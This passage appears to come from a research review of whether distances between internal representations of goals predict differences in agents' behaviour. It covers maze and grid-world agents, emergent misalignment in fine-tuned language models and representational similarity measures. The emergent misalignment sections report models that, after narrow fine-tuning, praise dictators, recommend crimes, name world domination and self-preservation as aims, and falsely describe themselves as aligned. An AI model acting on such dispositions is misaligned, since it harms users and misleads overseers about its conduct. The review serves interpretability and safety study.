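Ghosh, Gupta and Levine (2018), in *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, connect the two distances directly. They start with an agent that has already learned to reach any given state, and define the distance between two goals g₁ and g₂ as

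D(g₁, g₂) = average over states s of [ KL( π(·|s, g₁) ‖ π(·|s, g₂) ) + KL( π(·|s, g₂) ‖ π(·|s, g₁) ) ]

where π(·|s, g) gives the probabilities of the agent's actions in state s when its goal is g. This is a behavioural divergence. They then train a second network to give each goal a vector, so that the Euclidean distance between two vectors comes as close as possible to D.

Ghosh and colleagues give an example with three houses. Houses A and B stand close together, but a car has to take one road to reach A and a different road to reach B and C, so the learned vectors should put B near C and far from A. Similarly, in a simulated room divided by a wall, nearby points on opposite sides of the wall were far apart in the learned space. For a four-legged robot, moving the centre of mass changed the vector much more than bending the joints did. Ghosh and colleagues show these results as plots of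 the learned vectors, which makes it hard to judge how closely the distances match D.

Euclidean distances usually cannot match D exactly. Suppose three goals lead an agent to take the first of two actions with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in every state. Then D is 0.88 between neighbouring goals and 3.52 between the outer two. No three points can have these distances, because the distance between the outer two cannot exceed the sum of the two shorter distances, 1.76. Three points on a straight line can match the square roots of D, which are 0.94 and 1.88. Training on the square root would have suited Euclidean distance better in this example, since KL divergence grows with the square of a small change.

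Another experiment gives indirect evidence that the learned distances hold beyond the goals used to train them. Ghosh and colleagues trained the vectors on goals within a square 2 metres wide, then used them in a square 8 metres wide. They rewarded the agent for reducing the distance between its current state's vector and the goal's vector. Two kinds of robot learned to reach the distant goals about as well as they did with a hand-designed reward, and better than with the other learned representations. They would have learned poorly if the distances had been meaningless outside the smaller square.

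The method has two requirements that an auditor of a language model could rarely meet. First, the agent's policies must be random enough for the divergence to be finite. Ghosh and colleagues used an algorithm that rewards the agent for keeping its actions random, so an action becomes nearly certain only when the choice matters. Second, the method needs a good sample of states. They point out that averaging over only some states can miss differences that arise in others.

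Because Ghosh and colleagues trained the vectors to match behaviour, a match in their agents isn't evidence that one would arise without that training. Testing this would require an agent trained only to pursue its goals. One would correlate the distances between its internal goal vectors with D, using goals and states it had not trained on. Such agents are small and need little compute, and D is easy to compute for all pairs of goals.

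### Moving the cheese in a maze

An early attempt to find a goal inside a trained agent used a network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. In tests, it could be anywhere, and the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner instead. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the two routes divide to predict which it would do. They were right in 82.4 percent of mazes, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese.

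About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, of 16 × 16 numbers each. In 11 of the channels, the high values appeared where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these 11 channels with those from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed where the routes divide. It changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

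They could also redirect the agent by setting a single number in one channel to 5.5. The agent then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The effect was weaker for places far from the usual route to the top-right corner. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and averaged the probabilities of the moves that lead straight to each targeted square. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked even better, so other parts of the network must also track it.

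Distances between these edits do not reflect distances in the maze. Ignoring the values they replace, any two edits that each raise a different number to 5.5 are about 7.8 apart and have a cosine similarity of 0. By this measure, sending the agent one square further is as large a change as sending it to the other side of the maze. Real cheese produces high values over several neighbouring cells, so the activations for nearby cheese positions overlap a little, but activations that don't overlap are all about equally far apart.

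The channels also record where the cheese is, which differs from how strongly the agent pursues it, since the agent may still go to the corner when the cheese is visible. To change how strongly the agent pursued the cheese, Mini and colleagues built a "cheese vector". With the agent at the starting square, they took the activations for a maze with cheese and subtracted those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector as the agent moved through the maze made it much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding the vector had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent there, while subtracting it had no effect.

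Adding a vector and subtracting it move the activations by the same Euclidean distance, so distance alone cannot explain this result. At the starting square, a simple explanation for the cheese vector is that subtracting it gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese, which the network handles normally, while adding it gives activations that may not correspond to any maze. This also suggests that the vector represents the presence of cheese and not a desire for it. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting it was often equivalent to stopping the network from perceiving the cheese at its location.

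### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues studied a much larger agent, the open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B, in a similar environment. The model saw the whole grid as text, with one token for each cell, and wrote some reasoning before choosing each move. It ran 10 times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from open rooms to dense mazes. The instruction was always to reach the cell marked G in as few steps as possible.

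The researchers compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. In open rooms, every move was optimal, and in the densest mazes, 67 percent were. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the model was working toward G and not following a habit such as moving right. They also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's moves and the optimal policy. This behavioural divergence compares the model with its assigned goal, not one goal with another.

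Arghal and colleagues came closest to finding a second goal in the grids with a useless key. In these grids, 75 percent of the model's suboptimal moves were toward the key. In another test, two routes to G were equally short and one had a key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. It also reached G slightly less often than in matching grids without the key (71 against 76 percent), but with about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from games that keys lead to progress.

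They trained probes to identify the contents of each grid cell from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. A small neural network identified about 70 to 75 percent of cells correctly. Its best guess for the position of G was on average less than two steps from the true position, even in the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, accuracy on cells fell from 75 to 60 percent, while a separate probe's accuracy in predicting the first move rose from 42 to 66 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Before reasoning, this second probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing.

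A linear probe identified only 39 percent of cells, and Arghal and colleagues conclude from this that the model represents the grid nonlinearly. If so, straight-line distances between activations would be a poor measure of differences between grids. But their linear probe could not have done well however the model represented the grid, because it simply added a weighted contribution from the activation to one from the cell's coordinates. For a given activation, its score for "this cell is G" could therefore only rise or fall steadily across the grid, and could never peak at a cell in the middle. Predicting the coordinates of G from the activation alone would be a fairer test. When the researchers predicted the number of steps to G, linear probes explained 42 to 47 percent of the variance, compared with 36 to 40 percent for nonlinear probes.

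The decoded maps also helped to explain the model's errors. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 58 percent were optimal on the decoded map. Some of these will have matched by chance, since two of the four moves are often equally good. The rest suggest that the model was pursuing G with mistaken beliefs about where things were. Two agents with the same goal can therefore behave differently because their beliefs differ, so a test that relates goal vectors to behaviour has to hold beliefs constant.

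Arghal and colleagues then tried to change the model's move by replacing activations with those from a grid in which G or the agent was elsewhere. In 456 attempts, the move never changed when they replaced activations at one of three layers, either at the grid tokens or at the tokens around the reasoning. It did change when they replaced activations at every layer at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the action. So a large difference at a single layer can have no effect on the chosen move, even when a probe can read G's position from that layer.

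None of these measurements is a distance between goals, because the model's goal was to reach G in every grid the researchers probed. Moving G to another corner changes the activations and the best moves but not the goal. An instruction to stay as far as possible from G would reverse the goal without moving G, and a perfect probe for G's position would give the same output under both instructions. The probes also had no category for keys, and the researchers did not apply them to the grids with keys, where the model may have had a second aim.

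An experimenter could run a real test on the same grids by keeping each grid fixed and changing only the instruction, for example to reach G, to avoid G, to collect the key first, or to reach G without passing next to a wall.

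## Language models whose conduct was changed by fine-tuning

A designer chose the goals of the agents in mazes and grids, but fine-tuning can also change a language model's conduct in ways that nobody chose. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the flawed code alone does not explain it.

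Of the replies to eight selected questions, 20 percent were misaligned, compared with 6 percent for 48 questions fixed in advance. Other researchers have since produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. This effect is the best-studied case in which training changes something like a language model's aims. It also suits vector comparisons, because models fine-tuned from the same original usually keep the original's coordinate system.

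### Whether the models acquire a goal

Some of these models write as if they had new goals. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models trained on wrong answers to trivia questions listed world domination and self-preservation among the things they would pursue if no one controlled them. But a model that had only learned to write like a villain would give the same answers.

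Other misaligned models describe themselves as harmless. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of bad examples and asked each resulting model which of two AI systems it resembled. The models trained on medical, financial and sports advice chose the description of a misaligned system in 96 to 100 percent of runs. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned system every time, yet the worst of their ten replies to each question was harmful in 65, 97 and 92 percent of cases, respectively.

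The training may also change what a model takes to be true. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), emergent misalignment rotates the direction that separates true statements from false ones, so that its cosine with the original direction is about 0.58, compared with about 0.97 after training a model to play a character. A change in beliefs can change conduct while the goal stays the same, as with the grid-world agent that misread its map. For example, a model trying to help people would harm them if it mistook bad medical advice for good.

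For these reasons, it is safer to say that the vectors in this research represent a tendency to give harmful replies, which may or may not come from a goal.

### Judged words and actual choices

Goals determine actions, but most studies of emergent misalignment use another language model to rate the text of replies. *Persona Vectors in Games* compared such ratings with choices, though it steered a model instead of fine-tuning one. It added an altruism vector to the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B while the model played economic games. In one game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to a partner who cannot refuse the split. The model gave $15 on average without steering and as much as $55 with three times the vector added.

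The vector affected both words and choices, but not always equally. In a game about compensating another player for an earlier loss, adding five times the vector tripled the altruism ratings but raised the payment by only 50%. Adding a forgiveness vector raised the ratings in every game but made the choices less forgiving in several. In those games, an experimenter who measured behavioural divergence from the ratings would have got the direction of the change wrong. When a partner had betrayed it before, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent a cautious sum of around $30.

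Subtracting the altruism vector had weaker and less regular effects than adding it. In two games, subtracting more than twice the vector raised the offers, so moving in either direction could make the model more generous. The paper suggests that altruism and selfishness may not lie on a single line.

### Similar directions from different bad advice

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked whether models trained on different bad advice change in the same way. They computed a misalignment direction for each model as a difference of average activations. Nadaf reports that the cosine similarities between the models' directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers, whereas random directions would typically have cosine similarities within about 0.014 of zero.

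Soligo and colleagues also removed the direction to test its effect on behaviour. Removing a direction d of length 1 replaces each activation h with h − (h · d)d. Removing one model's direction at every layer reduced its share of misaligned replies from 17 to 0.25 percent. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 90 and 78 percent. In these models, directions with a high cosine similarity had a shared effect on behaviour. But all the pairs of directions were similar, so the experiment could not test whether a wider angle goes with a larger difference in behaviour.

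The same work reports a much lower cosine, 0.04, between two different kinds of vector. Soligo and colleagues trained one model with the simplest possible adapter, which computes a single number from its input, multiplies a fixed vector b by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. The adapter causes the misalignment, but b is almost at right angles to the misalignment direction d found in the activations.

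The vectors b and d can belong to the same mechanism even though they are nearly perpendicular, as with the orthogonal vectors that all produced code. Later layers can turn perpendicular vectors toward each other, and Nadaf reports that the effects of b and d on later activations reached a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. Removing the part of the adapter's update that lay along d also cut misalignment from 17 to 13 percent, about a quarter of the effect, although that part makes up only 0.04², or 0.16 percent, of b's squared length.

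### Bad advice rewritten as code

The models that Soligo and colleagues compared were all trained on advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, added models trained on code. They also converted some of the data from one format to the other. In the code version of the medical data, for example, the user asks for a function that decides whether someone may donate blood, and the function contains the bad advice. In another data set, which also makes models misaligned, the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

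| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
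| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

In the Qwen results, the directions are more similar for two data sets that share a format than for two that share content. The directions for medical advice and bad taste in music have a cosine of 0.80, although the data sets have little in common except that both consist of ordinary conversation. The directions for the same medical advice in two formats have a cosine of only 0.46.

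Some of that drop may be measurement error. Models trained on the code versions misbehaved about half as often, so there may have been fewer misaligned replies to average. If two measured directions share a part of length 1 and each also contains an independent error of length 1, their cosine is 0.5 even though the true directions are identical. Computing each model's direction twice, from separate halves of its replies, would show how large the error is. Differences in the content of the replies may also contribute. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that training on insecure code makes replies more code-like as well as more harmful. If a model's misaligned replies contain more code than its aligned ones, the direction measured from their difference partly represents code.

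Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48 percent to 1.30 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.28 percent. They take this as evidence against a single misalignment direction shared by all such models.

The result also counts against using the cosine to predict effects. Removing one direction more than tripled misalignment, although the cosine of −0.04 suggests that the two directions are unrelated and that removing one should not change the other's effect. Misalignment may have risen because removal sets to zero a component of the activation whose usual value the model depends on, as happened with massive activations. Li and colleagues did not remove a random direction for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the rise is specific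 to insecure code.

### How far the misbehaviour spreads

Li and colleagues' main positive finding concerns a different distance, the one between a prompt and the training data. Fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful replies to prompts that were closer to that data. They tested 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, all of which a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each prompt's activation at its last token and computed its cosine distance from the average activation of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate its reply to each prompt from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73.

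The original models are the main control. With the same prompts and settings, their average correlation was −0.07, so the pattern comes from the fine-tuning.

The figure of −0.73 still overstates how well distance predicts any one reply, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged them in groups of up to 20 before computing the correlation. If distance explained only 5 percent of the variance among single prompts, the correlation would be about −0.22. Averaging groups of 20 would leave that 5 percent almost intact but shrink the other 95 percent to about 4.75 percent of the original variance, which would strengthen the correlation to about −0.72. They also report the correlation at the best layer for each model, though it was negative at many other layers.

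The ratings are fairly noisy. On 200 replies, GPT-5.4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with a human's, and its agreement with two other language models was about the same. Random errors would weaken the correlation between distance and the ratings, not create it. A more serious problem is that open-ended prompts, which give a model more room to say something harmful, also tended to lie closer to the three sets of advice data. Li and colleagues did not find this pattern for insecure code, so those results are better evidence that distance itself matters.

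Euclidean distance can reverse the finding that prompts closer to the training data draw more harmful replies. For Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code, prompts farther from the training data by this measure drew more harmful replies. The activations at the chosen layer had an average length of about 62,000 and almost the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.99, so Euclidean distance mostly measured how long each activation was. Longer activations happened to go with more harmful replies.

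Both measures compare the activations of prompts, which the model computes before fine-tuning, so neither should be read as a distance between goals. Suppose someone fine-tuned a second copy of the model on good answers to the same medical questions. The two copies would give opposite advice, but the training prompts would have the same average activation, and every new prompt would be exactly as far from that average as it was for the first copy. The distance indicates how far a change in conduct is likely to spread to other prompts, but not what the change is or how large it is.

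Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen models with 32 billion parameters shifted the activations of training prompts and unrelated test prompts in similar directions. The more a test prompt's activation overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similar its shift was. At layer 32, a curve fitted to this overlap explained 73 to 84 percent of the variance, compared with 3 to 5 percent for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it explained less than 30 percent.

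How close two requests are may depend more on the type of task than on the subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models on misaligned examples of particular tasks, such as tutoring or giving critiques. The misbehaviour spread readily to the same task in other subjects, but much less to other tasks, even in similar subjects.

Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes to a prompt. Li and colleagues paraphrased eight questions or appended random tokens to them, which could change the harmfulness of the replies a great deal. The correlation between distance and harmfulness ranged from −0.23 to 0.07. A direction fitted to harmfulness scores on other prompts had higher correlations, from 0.33 to 0.75, but it had an advantage because it was fitted to the model's behaviour after fine-tuning, which the distance does not use.

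### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for the source of the misbehaviour in Qwen2.5-14B, which had not yet been misaligned. He had the model read the same reply under two system prompts, one describing the writer as reckless and the other as cautious. Since the reply was identical, the difference in activations reflected only the description of the writer. He did this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the four main directions of difference for each field. The subspaces spanned by these directions had an average overlap between fields of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random subspaces would score 0.0008.

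He also examined three models that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice. He compared how fine-tuning had shifted their activations, after removing what the shifts had in common for unrelated reasons. The remaining shifts pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity score of 0.90. The same calculation gave a score of 0.11 for matched random adapters.

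The interventions are stronger evidence that the subspace affects the model's conduct. The table gives the share of misaligned replies when Nadaf removed the subspace during fine-tuning or added it to the original model.

| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% | – |
| Removed from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Added to the original model at the highest usable strength | 45.4% | No misalignment |

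Removing the subspace from a model after fine-tuning had a smaller effect, eliminating 36 percent of the misalignment. The rest may depend on directions outside the subspace.

The random control for removal is not fully fair. It had the same number of dimensions as the persona subspace, but the persona subspace may contain much more of an activation's length, so removing it may have disturbed the model more. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so Nadaf cannot tell whether he blocked only misalignment or the model's ability to represent any bad character. The subspace overlaps with the direction for the model's usual assistant role, but this overlap does not explain the result, because removing only the part of the subspace at right angles to that direction still left no misaligned replies.

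All these measurements come from one model. Nadaf cites work by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which removing a persona direction during training also reduced misalignment in two other sizes of Qwen2.5. But when they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction during training, misalignment rose from 24 to 51 percent. They think the training compensated for the steering.

### The same attention heads

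Two models could have similar directions and still compute them with different parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this with three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the activation at layer 23 turned toward that model's misalignment direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five on this measure in all three models.

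They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs. Misaligned replies fell from 39 to 23 percent in the medical model, from 51 to 13 percent in the financial model and from 42 to 11 percent in the sports model. Replacing other heads from the same layers left the rates at 34, 55 and 43 percent. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 replies to each, and in the medical model most of the misalignment remained.

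Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another and measured the preference for fixed misaligned replies. The medical model's heads restored 59 percent of the effect of the financial model's own heads, while the financial model's heads had 110 percent of the effect of the medical model's own. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it could not predict this difference. Some of the difference may be noise, because the test used so few prompts.

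### One disposition or the format of the data

One reading of these results is that bad examples of any kind strengthen a single disposition the model already has. Nadaf favours a version in which the model infers what kind of author would write such replies. Li and colleagues argue instead that the change depends on the training data, including its format, and that talk of an evil persona is misleading.

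Most of the evidence for one disposition comes from models trained on advice. The work of Soligo and colleagues, Nadaf's score of 0.90 and the shared attention heads all involve medical, financial and sports data. Li and colleagues also found that these kinds of data give similar directions. Nadaf fine-tuned models on insecure code too, but only 2 to 5 percent of their replies were misaligned, compared with 5 to 8 percent for models trained on the same code with an educational explanation, so his models did not reproduce the contrast between the two kinds of training that made insecure code interesting.

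Weckauff and colleagues offer some evidence that the disposition extends to code. They trained each probe to recognise harmful replies from the activations of one of their six models, and each performed better than chance on every other model, including the one trained on insecure code. But all the models answered the same questions, so a probe that had only learned which questions tend to draw harmful replies would also transfer.

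The case against a persona is also weaker than Li and colleagues suggest. They instructed models to act evil and found an average correlation of −0.08 between harmfulness and distance from the insecure-code data, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But the results varied widely between models. Under the instruction, the correlation was 0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo, and Olmo's was almost the same after fine-tuning, at −0.65. The instruction therefore reproduced the fine-tuning pattern in one model, though not in general.

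The two readings are compatible if fine-tuning strengthens a shared disposition and teaches the model when and in what form to express it. A difference of averages would then contain both parts, and its cosine with another model's direction would depend on their relative sizes. The cosine of 0.46 for medical advice in two formats fits this account, since it is far below 0.80 but far above what random directions would give. To separate the parts, an experimenter could train models on every combination of several kinds of bad content and several formats until their misalignment rates match, then compute every direction from the same set of replies. The experimenter would also need to run the original model on those replies, because models fine-tuned from it may represent the same text similarly regardless of what fine-tuning taught them.

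Models can differ in important ways in their conduct even when their directions for a real disposition are similar. Weckauff and colleagues computed a direction for harmful replies in each of their models. The medical model's direction had cosines of 0.70 to 0.72 with those of the legal and security models, about the same as the 0.65 to 0.81 among the medical, financial and sports models. Yet the medical model described itself as misaligned, while the legal and security models described themselves as aligned. Within each model, the direction for harmful replies was nearly at right angles to the direction for describing itself as misaligned, so an auditor who compared only the directions for harmful replies would not have seen this difference.

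## Comparisons between separately trained networks

Unlike models fine-tuned from the same starting point, separately trained networks have no common coordinates, so the raw cosine between their vectors for a goal is arbitrary. If one network's activations have 2,048 entries and the other's have 4,096, the cosine is undefined. Researchers therefore give both networks the same inputs, compare how each arranges them in activation space, and ask whether networks with similar arrangements also behave alike.

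### Measures that ignore the choice of coordinates

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, catalogue more than 30 ways to make this comparison, according to which changes of coordinates each one ignores. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, ignores rotations and changes of overall scale. Let X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input and one column per coordinate, and subtract each column's average. Then

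CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the cosine similarity between two lists, one of the dot products between all pairs of inputs in the first network and one of the same products in the second. It is 1 if a rotation and a rescaling turn one arrangement into the other.

Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, is unchanged by any invertible linear map of either network's activations. It finds a weighted sum of coordinates in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The mean CCA is the average of these correlations.

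CCA and CKA can both give a perfect score for trivial reasons when there are few goals. Suppose an experimenter has vectors for 20 goals in each of two models with 4,096 dimensions. If the 20 vectors in each model are linearly independent, every CCA correlation is 1, whatever the goals are. CKA is 1 if the vectors in each model have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another, even if the experimenter shuffles the goals' labels in one model. A rank correlation between the two lists of distances avoids the problem with CKA, because it uses only pairs of different goals.

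### The same outputs from different representations

Klabunde and colleagues concluded in 2023 that one cannot generally expect the similarity of two networks' representations to correlate with the similarity of their outputs. As an exception, they said that if the outputs clearly differ, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the last layer accounts for the whole difference.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out the relation exactly for a simple network that multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden vector, then multiplies that vector by W₂ to get the output. By the reparameterisation argument, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix Q. The paper also describes all the other weights that solve a given task equally well.

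This example uses four inputs, a = (1, 1), b = (1, −1), c = (−1, 1) and d = (−1, −1), and three networks. The matrix diag(3, 1/3) triples the first coordinate and divides the second by 3, and the identity matrix I leaves both unchanged.

| Network | W₁ | W₂ | Hidden distance a to b | Hidden distance a to c | Output for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | I | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| 2 | diag(3, 1/3) | diag(1/3, 3) | 0.67 | 6 | (1, 1) |
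| 3 | I | −I | 2 | 2 | (−1, −1) |

Networks 1 and 2 give the same output for every input, but their CKA is only 0.72. Networks 1 and 3 have a CKA of 1, even though they give opposite outputs for every input. The mean CCA is 1 for both pairs, so it is correctly unaffected by the stretch in network 2 but does not detect the reversal in network 3.

Networks can solve the same task with very different hidden activations. Braun and colleagues, for example, chose weights that solve a task about the categories of objects while the hidden vectors form the outline of an elephant. In a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, they reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

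### Noise in the weights

Trained networks seldom look like elephants, and Braun and colleagues suggest a reason. If random noise disturbs the weights, with suitably scaled variances, the expected error rises with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where the columns of X are now the inputs. In the example, this sum is 10 for network 1 and 45.6 for network 2, so network 2 tolerates noise much less well. The lowest possible value is 8, which requires multiplying both hidden coordinates of network 1 by 0.71. All the networks that reach this minimum differ only by rotations, so they all have the same hidden distances, and the task determines what those distances are.

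Noise in the inputs has no such effect, because the error it causes depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for networks 1 and 2. Good performance on new data doesn't favour particular distances between hidden activations either. In the digit network, stretching the hidden activations without changing the outputs also made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

The restored link is weaker than proportionality. Their formulas imply that if a noise-resistant network's outputs vary nine times as much along one axis as along another, its hidden vectors vary only three times as much. With a suitable choice of scale, two inputs whose outputs are 9 apart along the first axis are 3 apart inside the network, while two whose outputs are 5 apart along the second are 5 apart inside, so hidden distances can rank pairs of inputs in the wrong order. Noise also doesn't remove the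 reversal in network 3, because the most noise-resistant networks for a task and for its exact opposite have the same hidden distances.

It is unclear how far this applies to large models. Braun and colleagues note that penalties on large weights might have a similar effect to noise. But minimising weight size alone produces different hidden distances, which also reflect how the inputs are arranged. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different distances if training favoured a different kind of simplicity in each.

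### Equal and nearly equal outputs

Networks such as language models convert their last vector into probabilities, which constrains that vector more tightly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models that apply the softmax formula to products of an input vector f(x) and a label vector g(y), which in a language model are the context and token vectors. If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and label, and their vectors span the whole space, then there is an invertible matrix A such that

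f(x) = A f′(x) for every input x

Even identical outputs therefore do not fix the cosines between context vectors, but they do guarantee a mean CCA of 1.

Two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly equal. Their proof rearranges the labels' vectors. Suppose a model has four labels A, B, C and D, whose vectors have length ρ and point right, up, left and down. For each input, f(x) has length 1 and points toward the correct label. A second model is the same except that C points up and B points left, and f(x) still points toward the correct label.

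When the correct label is A, the first model gives B a logit of 0 and C a logit of −ρ, and the second model does the reverse. With ρ = 3, both models give A a probability of 0.91, and the KL divergence between them is 0.13. With ρ = 10, both give A a probability of almost 1, and the divergence falls to 0.0005. But the vectors f(x) do not change with ρ. The vectors for A and C inputs point in opposite directions in the first model and are at right angles in the second, and no linear map can make opposite vectors perpendicular. The mean CCA stays at 0.5 for any ρ.

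The two models still differ in the probabilities they assign to unlikely labels. With ρ = 10, the first assigns B a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and C about 1 in 485 million, while the second swaps these probabilities. This difference adds very little to the KL divergence, even if B is a harmful action.

Nielsen and colleagues found the same kind of rearrangement in trained networks. They trained classifiers with a two-dimensional last vector on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one training run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean CCA of 0.55. This is good evidence that equally good models can differ internally, but the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal. Two dimensions also force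 the ten classes into a ring, where exchanging neighbours is easy.

They then constructed a distance between output distributions that does give a guarantee. It divides each model's log-probabilities by how much they vary, then measures how much the differences between the two models vary over inputs and over labels. Because it uses log-probabilities, a thousandfold change in probability counts even for a label the model almost never predicts. If this distance is at most ε and the vectors have M dimensions, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε. Since that measure never exceeds 1, the guarantee is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but 0.00012 for 4,096. The CIFAR-10 networks were 1.55 apart, too far for the guarantee to be informative.

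### What the logit distance bounds

A simpler distance appears in the follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. For each input, shift a model's logits so that they average zero, and call the resulting list u(x). The logit distance is

d = √( average over inputs of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖² )

The follow-up proves that

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

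where m is the number of dimensions of the last vector and μ is the variance of the logits in the m-th most variable direction. In the four-label example, d is 1.41ρ, so it rises from 4.2 to 14.1 while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. The bound then guarantees only that the mean CCA is at least 0, which is consistent with the actual value of 0.5.

A small logit distance between two models also bounds how much worse a linear probe for a concept can do in the second model than in the first. The bound holds only if the probe is retrained on the second model, because its old weights are defined in the first model's coordinates.

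KL divergence can bound the logit distance if every label always has a probability of at least τ, but the bound contains the factor 4(ln τ)²/τ. If the least likely token has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, this factor is about 2 × 10¹³, so the bound is useless for a language model.

The theory has a practical consequence for distillation, in which developers train a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher and others to minimise the logit distance. One set of images showed birds labelled with an attribute, such as crest colour, that a linear probe could read from the teacher's representations.

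| Data | Student minimises | Accuracy on labels | Probe accuracy on attributes | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL divergence | 0.999 | – | 0.58 |
| Synthetic | Logit distance | 0.999 | – | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 0.48 | – | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit distance | 0.49 | – | 0.76 |
| Birds | KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Birds | Logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

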